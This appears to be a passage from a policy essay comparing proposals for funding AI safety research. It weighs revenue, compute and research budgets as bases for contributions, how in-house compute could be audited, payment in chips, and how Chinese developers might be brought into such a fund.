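| Proposal | Who pays | Base | Where the money or compute goes | What would make a reluctant developer join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third for safety (2023 and 2024) | Companies and public funders | AI research budget | Mostly in-house | Public pressure |
| Venice funds (2024) | States, companies and philanthropists | No formula | Common funds | Nothing specific |
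| AI Futures Project (2026) | US frontier companies | Compute, from 5 to 25 percent | In-house with publication, or non-profits | Federal law |
| ptd (2026) | AI companies | 25 percent of compute by a set capability score | In-house | A delayed cost, or government pressure |
| Standards Authority (planned) | Mostly industry | No published rule | Common body | Possibly the value of its approval |
| Windfall clause with Bova and colleagues' condition (2021) | Whoever wins | Future profits | Good causes | A safer race, once all competitors sign |

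The base used to calculate contributions can matter as much as the percentage. Suppose three developers have to raise a fixed sum between them. A sells the most, B spends the most on research, and C gives most of its models away. If contributions are proportional to sales, A pays the most and the models C gives away don't count, but if they are proportional to research spending, B pays the most.

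| Developer | Revenue | Compute | Research budget | Owes by revenue | Owes by compute | Owes by research budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 20 | 7.2 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| B | 30 | 40 | 30 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| C | 10 | 20 | 10 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

B and C would both vote for revenue, and A might then refuse to join. In a fund with three or five members, everyone can easily work out how a change in the formula would affect each competitor, so an argument about the right principle quickly turns into an argument about who pays. Most members of a fund with thousands, like FINRA, can't predict those effects exactly.

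Revenue has the advantage that accountants already check it. But Google and Meta use AI inside search, advertising and other products, so somebody would have to decide how much of their revenue comes from AI. A developer that kept its most capable model for internal use would also owe nothing for it until the model helped bring in revenue, though that model might be the most dangerous. Nvidia is a particular problem because it mainly sells chips. A charge on AI revenue would probably make it the largest payer among the accord's six signatories, while a charge on compute use would cost it much less.

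Compute is a closer measure of the danger, and large amounts are hard to hide. Gan cites research showing that outsiders can detect and count compute, and that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. But the fund would need a way to convert between old and new chips, and a charge on all compute would fall on safety research and monitoring as well as on capability research.

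A charge on research budgets would fall on the work that makes AI more capable, so it may seem the fairest option. It would also penalise safety research unless members could deduct it, and a deduction would give them a reason to label as much of their research as possible as safety.

For a modest cash fund, I would expect revenue to cause the fewest disputes.

 Compute suits a larger scheme that a government enforces, because auditors would be inside the companies anyway.

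Any base needs frequent updates. In the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure, four times the $1.39 billion it spent a year earlier, according to figures that Gan cites. A charge of 1 percent on the previous year's spending would have taken only 0.25 percent of current spending. Using old figures also divides the cost badly when members grow at different rates. If two developers start out equal and one quadruples its compute while the other doubles it, the faster one should pay two-thirds but would still pay half. The fund could agree on its total budget a few years ahead, so that researchers can plan, and use the latest quarter's figures only to divide the cost.

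### Paying in chips

At that quarter's rate of spending, 25 percent of Anthropic's compute would be worth about $1.4 billion every three months. That contribution from one company would be about 25 times as much as the three pooled AI safety funds have announced in total.

A developer may prefer to pay in compute because it already has the chips and can keep some control over them. Researchers need compute, especially for experiments on large models, but they can't use it to pay salaries, and outside researchers may get little use from it without access to the developer's models. A developer could also donate old chips, or time on its chips when few customers want them, and count the donation at full price. The fund could prevent this by accepting compute only at a market price that the fund sets, and by letting researchers choose when to use it.

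In-house compute is harder to check. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job on its chips, sort the jobs into capability work and everything else, and publish the totals about every two weeks. An outside auditor would verify the totals. The company would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects it had classed as non-capability work, which would make it riskier to mislabel capability work.

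Dean and Larsen define capability work as any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. This definition stops a company from passing off product research as safety research, but it also excludes some valuable alignment research, such as better ways to train models on human feedback.

They think that thorough audits could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all compute, the error could be larger than the AI Futures Project's starting share of 5 percent. Audits this accurate would be more useful for enforcing a 25 percent share.

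Larsen and Dean's version, posted on the AI Futures Project's blog, adds a cap on capability work, such as 15 percent of compute. Companies might accept a cap more readily than a safety minimum because they could use the freed chips to earn money serving customers. For the same reason, a cap alone might lead to very little safety research.

### Chinese developers

The AI Futures Project's minimum share would bind only American companies, so Chinese developers could use the published research without paying. For most safety research, this would also be good for the companies that paid, because a model built carelessly in China could harm Americans too. American companies would worry more about published code that helps Chinese developers catch up.

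The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. It argues that the United States could therefore slow down for a while and speed up again if China came close. This argument is unlikely to reassure a developer that already thinks the lead is too small.

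A compute formula would be hard to apply in a fund with Chinese members, because each government would have to let foreign auditors see how its companies use their chips. The AI Futures Project expects each government to demand more access abroad than it would at home. Better hardware for monitoring chips could help, but companies and governments still have to develop it. Cash is simpler, because a bank can confirm a payment without learning anything about a model. The members could spend it first on methods for verifying claims about AI systems, which rivals can share more safely than evaluations. The Venice scientists also wanted to fund such methods.

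If a pledge took effect only once all competitors had signed, as in Bova and colleagues' windfall clause, any Chinese developer could veto it. A two-step pledge would avoid this. For example, American developers could each owe 0.5 percent of revenue once four of them had signed, and 1 percent once two Chinese developers had also signed. The fund could then start without China, and the Chinese developers would know that by joining they could double what the Americans paid.
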